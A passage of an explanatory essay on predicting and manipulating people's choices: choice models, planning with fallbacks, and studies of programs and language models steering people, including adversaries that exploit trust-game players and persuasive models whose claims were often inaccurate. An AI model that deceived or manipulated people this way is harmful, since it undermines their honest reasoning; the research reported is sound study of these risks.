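Experiments on groups solve part of this problem. Suppose a campaign phones a random half of a large sample of voters before an election. Turnout is 55% among those it phones and 50% among the rest, so the calls raise turnout by 5 percentage points. This would happen if 5% of people vote only if phoned and the calls affect nobody else. It would also happen if 30% vote only if phoned, while another 25% would have voted but stay at home because the call annoys them. From these results, the share who vote only if phoned could be anything from 5% to 50%.

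The difference determines how much the campaign could gain by predicting individuals. In the first case, phoning everybody works as well as phoning only the right people. In the second, phoning everybody raises turnout to 55%, but phoning only the 30% who respond well would raise it to 80%. Predicting individuals therefore helps a manipulator only if people respond differently to the same influence and he can tell in advance how each person will respond.

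### One push under each model

Suppose someone prefers drink A to drink B by *d* = 1.386, which gives her an 80% chance of taking A under the logit rule with β = 1. A manipulator uses a discount, a lie or a guilt trip to make B more attractive, or A less, by an amount *u*, leaving A with an advantage of *d* − *u*. The table shows her chance of taking B afterwards, assuming a tremble that makes her take the less attractive drink 20% of the time.

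| Size of push, *u* | Deterministic model | Logit rule | Tremble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.693 | 0% | 33% | 20% |
| 1.386 | tie | 50% | tie |
| 2.773 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 4.159 | 100% | 94% | 80% |

In the deterministic model, a push of 1.3 achieves nothing and a push of 1.4 always works. A manipulator who knows *d* exactly can use the smallest push that works, which may also be the one the target is least likely to notice. If he knows only that *d* is between 1 and 2, he can still be certain of success by pushing a little harder than 2, though this means offering a bigger discount or telling a bolder lie than he needed to.

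Under the logit rule, any push raises the chance that she chooses B, but no push makes it certain. A push as large as her original preference gives B only a 50% chance, and a push twice that size gives it an 80% chance. To reach 99%, he needs a push of almost 6, more than four times her original preference.

With a tremble, a push slightly larger than *d* raises the chance of B from 20% to 80%, and pushing harder doesn't raise it further. The remaining failures are slips, which he could reduce only by other means, such as a clearer order form.

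If her tastes vary from day to day, a manipulator with the same record of choices can badly misjudge the effect of a push. Suppose she prefers A by 3 after a good night and B by 3 after a bad one. If he knows only that she takes A on 80% of mornings, he might fit the logit rule and expect a push of 2 to raise the chance of B from 20% to 65%. That push would never change her choice, but one slightly larger than 3 would get her to take B every morning.

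He could also raise the chance that she picks B by hurrying her, since in the drift-diffusion model she then decides on less evidence. But hurrying can only move the odds towards even, so to make B the more likely choice he has to change what she thinks of the drinks.

### Ten steps or a million people

A manipulator may need one person to do a series of things. If there are ten steps and each independently has an 80% chance of going as he wants, all ten will do so only about 11% of the time. At 94% per step, he succeeds just over half the time. To be 90% sure of the whole series, he needs about 99% at every step. Under the logit rule, that takes an enormous push each time if she starts out preferring A as strongly as before. He also has to predict her later choices in situations that her earlier ones have created. He can therefore plan her behaviour far ahead only if she is close to deterministic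 and he knows her very well.

Influencing a large population is much easier. Suppose a million people each have an independent 20% chance of taking B, and a manipulator gives each of them a push of 0.1. Under the logit rule, each person's chance rises to about 21.6%. He can then expect around 216,500 people to take B instead of 200,000, and that total will typically vary by only about 400 through chance. He gains about 16,500 choices, although he can't tell which people changed their minds.

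This works even if nobody chooses at random. If each person is deterministic but some are nearly indifferent, a small push changes those people's choices, and the total can rise by the same amount as it would if people chose at random. The manipulator needs to know the average effect of the push, which he can estimate from an experiment on a sample. However many people he targets, his prediction can still fail if that estimate is wrong or if some event changes everybody's mind at once.

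### Programs trained to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a program could learn to steer people by using records of how others had behaved when nobody was trying to steer them. They trained a small neural network to imitate the people in the records, then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network towards a chosen result. Finally, they tried the adversary on new people.

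In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and each choice earned them a cent or nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, with the goal of making people choose one of them, the target. Each square had to pay exactly 25 times over the task, so the adversary could not make the target pay more often. The 157 people who played against it still chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal payments might suggest. The adversary mostly let the other square pay when the person was unlikely to choose it, so people seldom saw those payments.

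In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about how the person was doing. People made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third task was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent, and the adversary chose how much to give back. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, which encouraged people to send more, then sharply cut its repayments and gave nothing back in the last round. Another version was designed to use the same predictions to make both players' earnings equal, and it produced smaller gaps between them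 than random repayments did.

The adversary depended heavily on having the right model. In the two-square task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard rule for learning from rewards. This second adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73% of the time, but it got the network that imitated people to do so only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on that network reached 76%. Training against the wrong theory of how people learn therefore reduced the adversary's advantage over an even split by about two thirds.

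The drop from 76% against the network to 70% against real people may have a similar cause. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from those the network had learned from. They also warn that an adversary can create situations that rarely occur when nobody interferes, so the data contain little evidence about how people will respond to them. Forecasting the effects of interventions from undisturbed behaviour becomes harder the further a manipulator departs from what people are used to.

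These results show that a program can influence people's choices by predicting them, but the conditions strongly favoured the program. Participants had no particular reason to suspect an opponent, each choice was worth at most a cent, and the program controlled everything about the task that mattered. Ohad Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein later held a competition in which researchers designed payment schedules for the same kind of task. The most successful schedule came from a quantitative model of choice rather than general psychological principles, which suggests that the earlier result was not due to chance.

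### Persuasion by language models

Outside the laboratory, a manipulator usually has to work by talking to people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which language models tried to change people's opinions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, their ratings moved about 9 points more than those of a control group that nobody tried to persuade.

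The experiments also tested how much more persuasive the models became with information about the person. In some conversations, the model received the person's initial opinion and her explanation of it. Other versions used this information, along with nine facts such as age, gender and party, to train the model or to choose its replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, and no version added more than 1 point. By comparison, telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added about 2.3 points over just telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

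Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model trained on past conversations to predict which of several possible replies would change the person's mind most. This is close to what a manipulator needs, because it forecasts the effects of different interventions. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points for open-source models and about 0.6 points for models that large companies had already trained extensively. Most of the persuasive effect was present without this prediction.

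Personalisation may have added so little because people respond to political arguments in similar ways. Or people may differ a great deal in ways that a few facts about them do not reveal. The digital-twin experiments make the second explanation plausible, since even 500 of a person's answers hardly improved predictions of her other answers. A manipulator who knew someone intimately might gain more, but these experiments do not test that.

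A model with no advance information about a person can still adapt to what she writes. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Adaptation probably explains some of that difference, but a conversation also has room for more arguments, so it is hard to say how much.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, and the experimenters paid them to research the arguments beforehand. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking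 to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could say, not from insight into the individual. They wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the experimenters limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The models' lead was clear in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. These results fit the example of the million people, where a manipulator succeeds with an influence that works on average.

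Changing someone's opinion may not change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in earlier research, a persuader's effects on attitudes and on actions could be uncorrelated. They therefore ran another experiment in which participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a language model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. But giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing one's vote or job.

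Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

Whether these conversations count as manipulation depends on the account. They resembled ordinary persuasion in offering facts and evidence, but many of the claims were wrong. In the 2025 experiments, about 30% of claims were inaccurate in the versions designed to be most persuasive, compared with 16% on average. In the 2026 experiments, people mostly could not tell which claims were inaccurate, and those claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. On the trickery account, knowingly using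 false claims to persuade people is manipulation. On Michael Klenk's broader account, influence is manipulation when the influencer doesn't care whether it reveals good reasons, which would cover someone who used a model to persuade people without checking what it said.

### Control without prediction

A person can sometimes control a thing without being able to predict it. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will start to fall, but a person can keep it upright by watching it and moving her hand. Researchers at AI Impacts argued that chaos makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, but suggested that unpredictable people might still be controllable in this way.

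The controller would have to meet two conditions. He must be able to act on the person in the same way as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and he must correct each deviation before it grows too large. Suppose he intervenes every τ seconds. A small deviation grows by a factor of e^(λτ) between interventions, where λ is the rate at which errors grow, and each intervention leaves a fraction *k* of the deviation in place. He keeps control only if

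*k* · e^(λτ) < 1

If the deviation doubled every 0.3 seconds, the fastest rate seen in epileptic seizures, someone who intervened once a second would have to remove just over 90% of it each time, or about 99.999% if he intervened every five seconds. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply, so no conversation like theirs could control brain activity that diverged this fast.

The first condition may be even harder to meet. If her brain amplifies the random motion of its own molecules, he would have to make corrections inside it at the scale of atoms. If that motion averages out before it affects anything larger, the disturbances that matter come from outside it, and he can influence at least some of what she sees and hears. AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely control a human brain.

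But a manipulator does not need that much control, because he only wants a particular choice and does not care about the exact state of every neuron. Suppose each attempt to get someone to sign a petition has an independent 80% chance of success. If he can see when he has failed and try again, he will succeed within three attempts more than 99% of the time. Or suppose he wants the woman in the café to take B on half of all mornings. He can keep her average near 50% by pushing harder when she has been taking A too often and easing off when she has been taking B too often, even if he has no idea what she will order tomorrow.

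Correction is much less useful when there is only one chance. A juror gives one verdict, and a manipulator who learns afterwards that his push failed cannot try again. Even when he can try again, the attempts are often not independent. Someone who refused to sign a petition because she disagrees with it will probably refuse again. Frequent correction also makes the influence more obvious, and people who notice it may resist.

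No experiment has directly tested the claim about controllability. The closest evidence here is Dezfouli and colleagues' two-square task, in which the adversary adjusted the payments after every choice. The adversary got people to choose the target 70% of the time, which is substantial influence but far from complete control, even though the task was designed to maximize its influence. The persuasion experiments suggest that lasting control of opinions would require continued contact, since most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within months. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to study whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

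### Foreseen choices and freedom

Compatibilists think a choice can be free even if the past fixed it and someone could predict it perfectly, provided that it comes from the person's own desires and reasoning in the right way. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that people confidently predict each other's behavior all the time. He was certain that a friend he knew to be honest and rich would not stab him in Hume's house to steal a silver inkstand. The friend's character makes this predictable, but it would be odd to conclude that he isn't free when he leaves the inkstand alone.

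Libertarians about free will (unrelated to political libertarians) reply that a choice is not free if earlier events made it inevitable. If a predictor could deduce the choice with certainty from the state of the world a century earlier, they argue, the person was not its ultimate source. They can still accept Hume's example. The philosopher Robert Kane argues that only some free choices must be undetermined, chiefly those in which a person is torn between options. These choices form her character, which may then make her later behaviour predictable. Under the logit rule, a small push has the most effect on near-even choices like these, so the choices that matter most to Kane may be the easiest for a manipulator to influence.

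Compatibilists object that an undetermined choice looks like luck. If exactly the same woman, with the same reasons, could have chosen either way, it is hard to see how the difference between the two outcomes is up to her. Kane answers that she was trying to make both choices and had her own reasons for each, so whichever she makes is hers.

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt used a manipulator who predicts people to argue that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would step in and make him do it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible.

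Libertarians reply by asking how Black knows what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that the past fixes it, which libertarians think rules out freedom. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still decide differently after Black has chosen not to interfere. This is a strong reply to Frankfurt's original example, although his defenders have since constructed versions meant to avoid it.

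Another argument for the libertarian side starts from much more extreme manipulation than Irving's. Suppose neuroscientists secretly gave a man all his beliefs and desires so that he would commit a theft. Most people would say that he did not act freely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the "manipulation argument" treats living in a deterministic universe as similar, because in both cases things outside a person's control determine what he does. Compatibilists can reply that the cases differ, for example because an ordinary person develops his own values over many years. They can also accept the comparison and say that the man would be free if he could still reason normally about what to do.

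In *It's OK if "My Brain Made Me Do It"* (2014), Eddy Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter tested what people without philosophical training think about perfect prediction. Participants read about future technology that would let neuroscientists predict all of a woman's decisions, including her votes, from her earlier brain activity. Most still said that she had free will and was responsible for what she did. Their answers changed when the technology also let the neuroscientists manipulate her decisions. The results were similar when the predictions came from mind readers instead of brain scans.

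These experiments suggest that people are troubled by the thought of someone else controlling them, not by prediction itself. They do not settle whether compatibilism is true, and participants may not have fully accepted the story. David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and Shaun Nichols (2017) found evidence that people reading such stories bring in their own belief that choices are undetermined. Someone who assumes that the woman could still have surprised the scientists has not considered a perfectly predictable person.

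Ordinary manipulation is much less complete than the manipulation in these stories. When the manipulator gave a million people a small push, 216,500 of them took B. Assuming the push turned nobody away from B, about 92% of those people would have taken it anyway. The rest cannot tell that the push changed their choice. If he pushed people by lying, he lied to all million, including those whose choice stayed the same. This is a reason to doubt that manipulation is wrong only because of the choices it changes.

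## Why a plan that depends on people needs alternatives

A manipulator's plan that needs someone to take ten steps works only if that person does what the planner expects, and the same is true of plans for a wedding, a merger or a military campaign, which depend on many people. Departures, meaning any acts other than those most likely under the planner's model, can be rare for each person but still common across the whole plan.

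### Twenty people at 95%

Suppose a plan works only if 20 people each do one thing, and each does it 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 act as predicted is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With five people it would be 77%, and with 50 it would be 8%. Even with forecasts that are right 95% of the time, the 20-person plan would fail almost two times in three, and few of the forecasts of individuals in the earlier sections were that accurate.

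Now suppose every step allows one second attempt, which also succeeds 95% of the time, regardless of why the first failed. A step then fails only 0.25% of the time (0.05²), and the whole 20-step plan succeeds with probability 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%, even though the people are no easier to predict. To do as well without second attempts, the planner would need 20 people who each act as predicted 99.75% of the time.

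The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky used the same multiplication to explain why government programmes stall. A programme needs many approvals, and the chance of getting all of them is so low that the success of any federal programme seems paradoxical. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that this result depends on the model's assumptions and that the probabilities had no empirical basis. The same objection applies to the example of the 20 people, because the 95% is made up and the assumption of independence often fails.

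### Departures that share a cause

Suppose instead that all 20 people act as predicted on 19 days out of 20, and that a rumour scares them all off on the remaining day. Each person still departs from the prediction 5% of the time, but the plan now succeeds 95% of the time without any second attempts. When it fails, trying again the same day doesn't help because the rumour is still going round, but trying again on another day would help a lot if the rumour had died down.

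Each person's record looks the same in both cases, so a forecaster who studied the 20 people one at a time could be perfectly calibrated about all of them and still not know whether the plan has a 36% or a 95% chance of success. She would also have to check whether their departures fell on the same days. The correlation between departures therefore matters as much as their rate. Halving the rate to 2.5% while keeping the departures independent would raise the plan's chance only from 36% to 60%.

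Correlation between people's failures makes a plan that needs everyone more reliable, but a plan that needs only one of them less reliable. If either of two drivers can make a delivery and each fails to turn up 5% of the time, the delivery fails 0.25% of the time when their absences are independent and 5% of the time when they are always absent together. The second driver is therefore a poor backup if both hear the same rumours and stay away because of them. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that they can undo the benefit of redundancy.

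Most backups are probably neither fully independent nor useless. Safety analysts at nuclear plants have a formula for the cases in between, which comes from a 1983 handbook on human error known as THERP. Let *k* be the chance that a second action fails when nothing has gone wrong before it, and let *a* be its dependence on the first action, from 0 to 1. Then

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

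The table applies the handbook's five values of *a* to the plan with 20 people, assuming that the two attempts at each step are linked but the steps are independent of one another.

| Dependence | *a* | Second attempt fails after a first failure | Whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5% | 95% |
| Low | 1/20 | 10% | 91% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 19% | 83% |
| High | 1/2 | 53% | 59% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 36% |

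Even moderate dependence more than triples the plan's failure rate, from 5% to 17%.

Analysts have used these values for over forty years, although the handbook documented no basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) tried to estimate dependence from the errors of students starting up a simulated reactor. In eight example pairs of actions, *a* ranged from about 0.2 to 1. These estimates are very rough because both actions in each pair failed together only once or twice. Dependence tended to be lower when the two actions were different types of task or used different parts of the display, which suggests that a backup should differ from what it replaces. But dependence was higher when the two actions needed different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park describe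 all these findings as preliminary.

A backup is independent if it won't fail for the same reason as the original plan, so the right one depends on why the person didn't act as expected. If she pressed the wrong button, the planner can ask her again. If she was in a bad mood, it may be better to wait a day. If she disagrees with the plan, the planner needs someone else, preferably someone who does not share her objection.

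### What a reserve is worth

Suppose a departure has a 5% chance of happening and would cost the planner 100. A fallback would reduce that cost to 20. Her expected loss is 5 without the fallback and 1 with it, so she should pay up to 4 to have it ready:

highest price worth paying = 0.05 × (100 − 20) = 4

If she can wait to buy the fallback until she needs it, it is worth up to 80 to her then. If a loss of 100 would bankrupt her, she may reasonably pay more than 4 in advance, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

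A planner with a deterministic model prepares no fallback, because her model gives no probability to people departing from its predictions, and any reserve looks like waste. She also sees no advantage in a plan that needs five people over one that needs 20, because both look certain to work. The mistake comes from treating the model as complete. A determinist who admits that she does not know all the causes of people's choices will still keep a reserve.

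She needs only a rough estimate of the probability. A reserve that costs 3 is worth buying if the chance of a departure is above 3/80, or 3.75%, so estimates of 5% and 15% lead to the same decision.

One objection is that she could spend the money on a better forecast instead. Buying the reserve every time costs her 4 on average, which is 3 for the reserve plus an expected loss of 1. Suppose a forecaster can pick out 10 occasions in every 100, and those 10 include four of the five departures. If she buys the reserve only on those 10, she pays 30 for reserves and loses 80 on the four covered departures and 100 on the uncovered one. The total is 210, or 2.10 per occasion, so the forecast is worth up to 1.90 per occasion.

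A reserve helps whether or not the prediction error can be reduced, but better forecasting helps only if it can. Forecasting is the better choice when somebody already knows what causes people to depart from the prediction and can easily check the relevant fact, as when a waiter can ask a customer how she slept.

### Crowds and pivotal people

Among 10,000 people who each have an independent 5% chance of departing, about 500 will depart, with a standard deviation of about 22 (√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95)). A planner who provides for 560 departures will have provided for enough of them more than 99% of the time, without needing to know who will depart. An airline can overbook its flights on this basis.

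Very weak links between people are enough to spoil this. If the correlation between any two people's departures is 0.01, the standard deviation becomes

√(475 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.01)) ≈ 219

which is ten times as large. Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.01 by watching two people, but with 10,000 it makes 560 an unsafe allowance.

Predicting the total also helps little when the plan's failure threshold is close to that total. If about 500 people are expected to leave and the plan fails when more than 500 do, it will fail about half the time, even though the planner can forecast the number of departures to within a few per cent.

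When a plan depends on one person's choice, the uncertainty doesn't average out as it would across a crowd. If a festival needs a farmer's consent to use his field, and he gives it 95% of the time, one festival in 20 will not take place, however well the organisers estimate ticket sales. They should probably spend less effort on predicting the crowd and more on finding a second field.

The organisers could also change the plan so that the farmer is more likely to agree. Zeckhauser (1981) developed this idea for legislation in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*. The chance that others will adopt a policy depends on who gains from it, who loses and by how much, so the policy that would be best if adopted may be a bad one to propose. For example, a policy worth 100 with a 40% chance of adoption is worth 40 on average, while a weaker policy worth 70 with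 an 80% chance is worth 56. Zeckhauser searched ten pieces of environmental legislation for ways to spread the costs and benefits, such as introducing a policy in phases or attaching it to another bill.

### Deciding what to cover

Real plans rest on dozens or hundreds of assumptions about people, and no planner can prepare a fallback for each. RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for the US Army to choose which assumptions to focus on. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) tells planners to list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both important to the plan and liable to fail within the period it covers.

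In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, Dewar illustrates it with a dinner for two at a restaurant on Friday. The plan only works if the other person is free, which is a shaky assumption for a first date but a safe one for a spouse's birthday. The planner then looks for signposts, or warning signs that an assumption is failing, such as a "no" to the invitation. Shaping actions, such as phoning ahead to reserve a table, make an assumption more likely to hold. Hedging actions prepare for an assumption to fail. If the planner's car has been unreliable, he can ask a neighbour today whether he could borrow hers on Friday.

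Dewar thinks the main benefit is exposing assumptions that the planner never noticed making, such as that his guest likes seafood. A planner can use a model of a person only to predict choices he has thought to ask about, so a 5% chance of error in those predictions does not include this kind of mistake.

The Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke made alternative plans for the choices he was least able to predict. According to the military history site StrategyPage, he was fairly certain that Austria-Hungary would not break with Germany, because it needed German help against Russia. He was much less certain what Russia would do, so from the late 1870s he planned for a war against France and Russia together, although he preferred to avoid one through diplomacy. In RAND's terms, the war plan was a hedging action and the diplomacy was a shaping action.

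There is little evidence that the method improves results. Dewar and colleagues accept that no short-term test can prove a planning method works, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Their most striking case is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which had considered what would happen if the oil exporters' cartel, OPEC, stopped acting together. Shell held back from buying other oil companies at high prices while its competitors did. When the oil price fell, it could buy reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier. But this is a single success reported after the event, and firms that spent money preparing for a collapse that never came are rarely written about.

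### What the alternatives cost

A contingent plan specifies in advance how to respond to each of several things people might do. The number of cases can grow very fast as more people are involved. If 20 people may each act as predicted or not, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, and in all but one of them at least one person doesn't act as predicted. Even if a planner could write a response to each combination, nobody would remember them all.

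Dewar and colleagues recommend preparing for each failed assumption separately instead of for every combination of failures, which reduces the number of responses for 20 assumptions from 1,048,575 to 20. They make an exception for combinations that clearly need special treatment. They also suggest developing only a few imagined futures in detail, because business planners have found more than about six unwieldy.

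Planning for each failure separately works if the responses don't interfere with each other. If they all rely on the same spare person, that person can't cover for everyone when two or more of the 20 people depart, which happens 26% of the time. The planner can often prepare for a number of departures regardless of who departs. Suppose she recruits three extra people, each able to do any of the 20 jobs and each with the same 5% chance of departing. The plan then works as long as no more than three of the 23 depart, which is about 97% of the time. That is slightly better than having 20 backups who can each do only one job, and it takes 17 fewer people. Using shared backups requires interchangeable jobs and enough time to move people around.

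A planner also needs only one response to a shared cause, however many people it affects. A planner who has thought about the rumour can prepare one denial instead of 20 replacements.

A fallback can also make the departure more likely. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where it is best to stand still and look fierce because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. A speaker who learns that the organisers have booked a substitute may feel insulted, or feel free to cancel. In the earlier example, a reserve costing 3 reduced the average cost from 5 to 4. If the reserve also raises the chance of a departure from 5% to 10%, the average cost goes back up to 5 (3 + 0.1 × 20), the same as without a reserve.

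Sometimes a planner can avoid this by keeping the fallback secret, or by not preparing it until she sees signs of trouble. A fallback can also have the opposite effect. A supplier who knows the planner cannot replace him can threaten to leave unless she pays more, but that threat is much weaker if she has an alternative supplier.

### Plans that work whatever people do

Instead of preparing for a departure, a planner can choose a plan that does not depend on the person at all. Such a plan is usually worse when everyone behaves as expected. Suppose the planner in the reserve example could do without the other person for a fixed cost of 8. If the reserve costs 3, her options are:

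| Plan | Cost if the person acts as predicted | Cost if the person departs | Cheapest on average when the chance of a departure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the person | 0 | 100 | below 3.75% |
| Rely on the person, with a reserve | 3 | 23 | between 3.75% and 25% |
| Do without the person | 8 | 8 | above 25% |

The fallback is the best choice when the person is fairly predictable, and by a comfortable margin when she departs from what is expected only 5% of the time. If she departs one time in three, it makes more sense to stop relying on her.

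The table assumes that the planner knows roughly what the chance is. Often she does not, especially in situations unlike any in her data, where the digital twins also did badly. Researchers call this deep uncertainty, and Robust Decision Making, another method from RAND, is designed for it. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes using computers to test strategies against a very large number of plausible futures, instead of to improve the prediction. The aim is to find a strategy that does reasonably well in most of those futures, even if it is not the best in any.

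Zhang and MacKenzie (2017), in *Analyzing Different Decision Making Methods for Situations with Deep Uncertainty*, give a formula for how far to trust a best estimate:

*V* = *z* · *R*(best estimate) + (1 − *z*) · *R*(worst case)

*R* is regret, the extra cost compared with the plan that would have been best for what the person actually did. The planner sets *z* between 0 and 1 according to her confidence in the estimate, and picks the plan with the lowest *V*. With an estimate of 5%, the plan with a reserve has an expected regret of 3.6 and a worst regret of 15, while doing without the person has an expected regret of 7.6 and a worst regret of 8. The reserve plan has the lower *V* at *z* = 0.8 (5.9 against 7.7), but the higher *V* at *z* = 0.3 (11.6 against 7.9). The two plans tie when *z* is about 0.64. Relying on the person with no reserve has a worst regret of 92, and its *V* is higher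 than the reserve plan's at every value of *z*, even at complete confidence.

Zhang and MacKenzie conclude that maximising expected utility suits planners who are confident in their probabilities, and that robust methods are less sensitive to errors in those probabilities. A planner who uses robust methods still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and including a sufficiently disastrous one would make almost any plan look bad. For many purposes, every plan can also fail because of what people do. Even a theatre with trained understudies cannot put on a play if no actors turn up.

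### Deciding later

In an essay of 1871, Moltke wrote that a general cannot plan "with any certainty beyond the first contact" with the enemy's main force. His reason, according to the quotation site WIST, was that a victory or defeat changes the situation so much that nobody can see past the first battle. His claim was about how far ahead a detailed plan is worth making, but people usually shorten it to "No plan survives contact with the enemy", which makes planning sound futile. His army planned in great detail up to the first battle, and every unit knew in advance how it would travel to its position.

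A planner who follows this advice commits only to the next step, sees what people do, and plans again. She makes at most 20 decisions for 20 people and never has to work out responses to the million combinations that did not occur. Each choice she observes also lets her revise her model of the person. Replanning is especially useful when early choices matter most, because forecasts of later ones depend on situations that do not exist yet.

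Waiting until the person leaves and then improvising a fallback can also lead to a smaller average loss than keeping a reserve. Suppose that, in the example above, a hurried fallback would limit the total loss to 50. If the chance of a departure is 5%, the average loss from waiting is 2.5, compared with 4 for the reserve. The reserve has the smaller average loss only when the chance of a departure exceeds 10%.

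But waiting works only if the planner finds out in time. Under Dewar and colleagues' test, she can wait if there will be a warning before the assumption fails and it will leave enough time for her response to take effect. If there will be no warning, she can wait only if she can respond quickly enough after the failure. Otherwise, she should consider acting now. Suppose it takes a day to find a replacement for Saturday's speaker. The organisers can wait if the speaker would cancel by Thursday, but if she might not turn up at all, they need someone ready beforehand. The warning also has to be genuine, and a person who means to let the planner down may have reason to hide that intention.

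Other people's plans also limit how long a planner can wait. Printers, caterers and allies want commitments in advance, and if each of 20 people waits to see what the others do, nobody starts. After a juror's vote or a surprise resignation, it may be too late to change the plan.

A planner who intends to decide later can choose only among the options still open by then, so she may have to spend effort or money now to keep them open. Dewar and colleagues give the example of a picnic that may have to move indoors if it rains. The organisers can leave the table outside until it starts to rain, but before then they should clear a space for it indoors and agree who will carry it.

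## Planning methods that treat people as partly unpredictable

A planner who follows Moltke's advice and decides again after each step has to work out what every surprise means. If a supplier who has always delivered on time misses a delivery, he may have made a mistake or stopped caring about the contract, and the planner should respond differently in each case.

### What a departure tells the planner

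A strictly deterministic model of the supplier gives the missed delivery a probability of zero. Once he misses it, the model is refuted and can't help the planner predict what he will do next. If she starts with several deterministic models and crosses off each one that fails, a single slip by the supplier eliminates the right model for good. If every model ruled out what happened, she has none left.

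Stochastic models let a planner compare explanations for what she observes. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each. Suppose she starts with odds of 19 to 1 that a supplier is reliable, and expects a reliable supplier to miss 5% of deliveries and an unreliable one to miss 50%. A missed delivery is ten times as probable if he is unreliable, so the odds that he is reliable fall to 1.9 to 1. After a second miss, the odds are about 5 to 1 that he is unreliable.

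| Departures so far | Odds that he is reliable | Chance that he departs next time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 to 1 | 7% |
| One | 1.9 to 1 | 21% |
| Two | 1 to 5.3 | 43% |

In the last section's example, a reserve was the cheapest plan up to a 25% chance of a departure. With those costs, she should keep a reserve after the first miss and stop relying on him after the second. Her trust recovers more slowly, because each on-time delivery multiplies the odds that he is reliable by only 1.9 (0.95/0.5), so it takes four to make up for one miss.

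This calculation treats the two misses as independent evidence. If the same strike caused both, she learns almost nothing new about the supplier from the second. She may also have considered too few explanations. A supplier who misses every Tuesday delivery, for example, fits neither of her models, and she will keep adjusting the odds between them until she thinks of a third.

### Forecasts that widen when they fail

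Robots that move near people need to make this kind of update several times a second. An early method comes from Fisac, whose team worked on a small drone that has to cross a room while someone is walking in it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, started from what roboticists call the noisily rational model. This is the logit rule applied to each step a person takes. The drone's program has a list of places she might be walking to, and it gives a step a higher probability the shorter the total route through it:

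P(step) ∝ exp(−β × (length of the step + distance left to the goal))

Suppose she is 5 metres from her goal and can take a one-metre step straight towards it or sideways. Her route is 5 metres long if she steps straight and about 6.1 metres if she steps sideways. The sideways step has a probability of about 1 in 59,000 if β = 10 and 49% if β = 0.05. If the program had initially assigned the high value a thousand times the probability of the low one, a single sideways step would make the low value about 29 times as likely as the high one.

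Roboticists usually call β the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treated it as a measure of how far to trust the model, because a woman who steps around spilt coffee is perfectly rational even if the drone's map doesn't show the coffee. Likewise, in the example of the two drinks, the β that the forecaster fitted depended partly on his not knowing how the woman had slept.

The program takes in her tracked position, her possible goals and about ten candidate values of β. It then repeats four steps:

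1. It updates the probability of each β from her latest movement.
2. It projects her possible movements forward, which gives a probability for each place she might be at each future moment.
3. It searches for a flight path and rejects any point where the chance of a collision is above 1%.
4. It flies the first part of that path and starts again.

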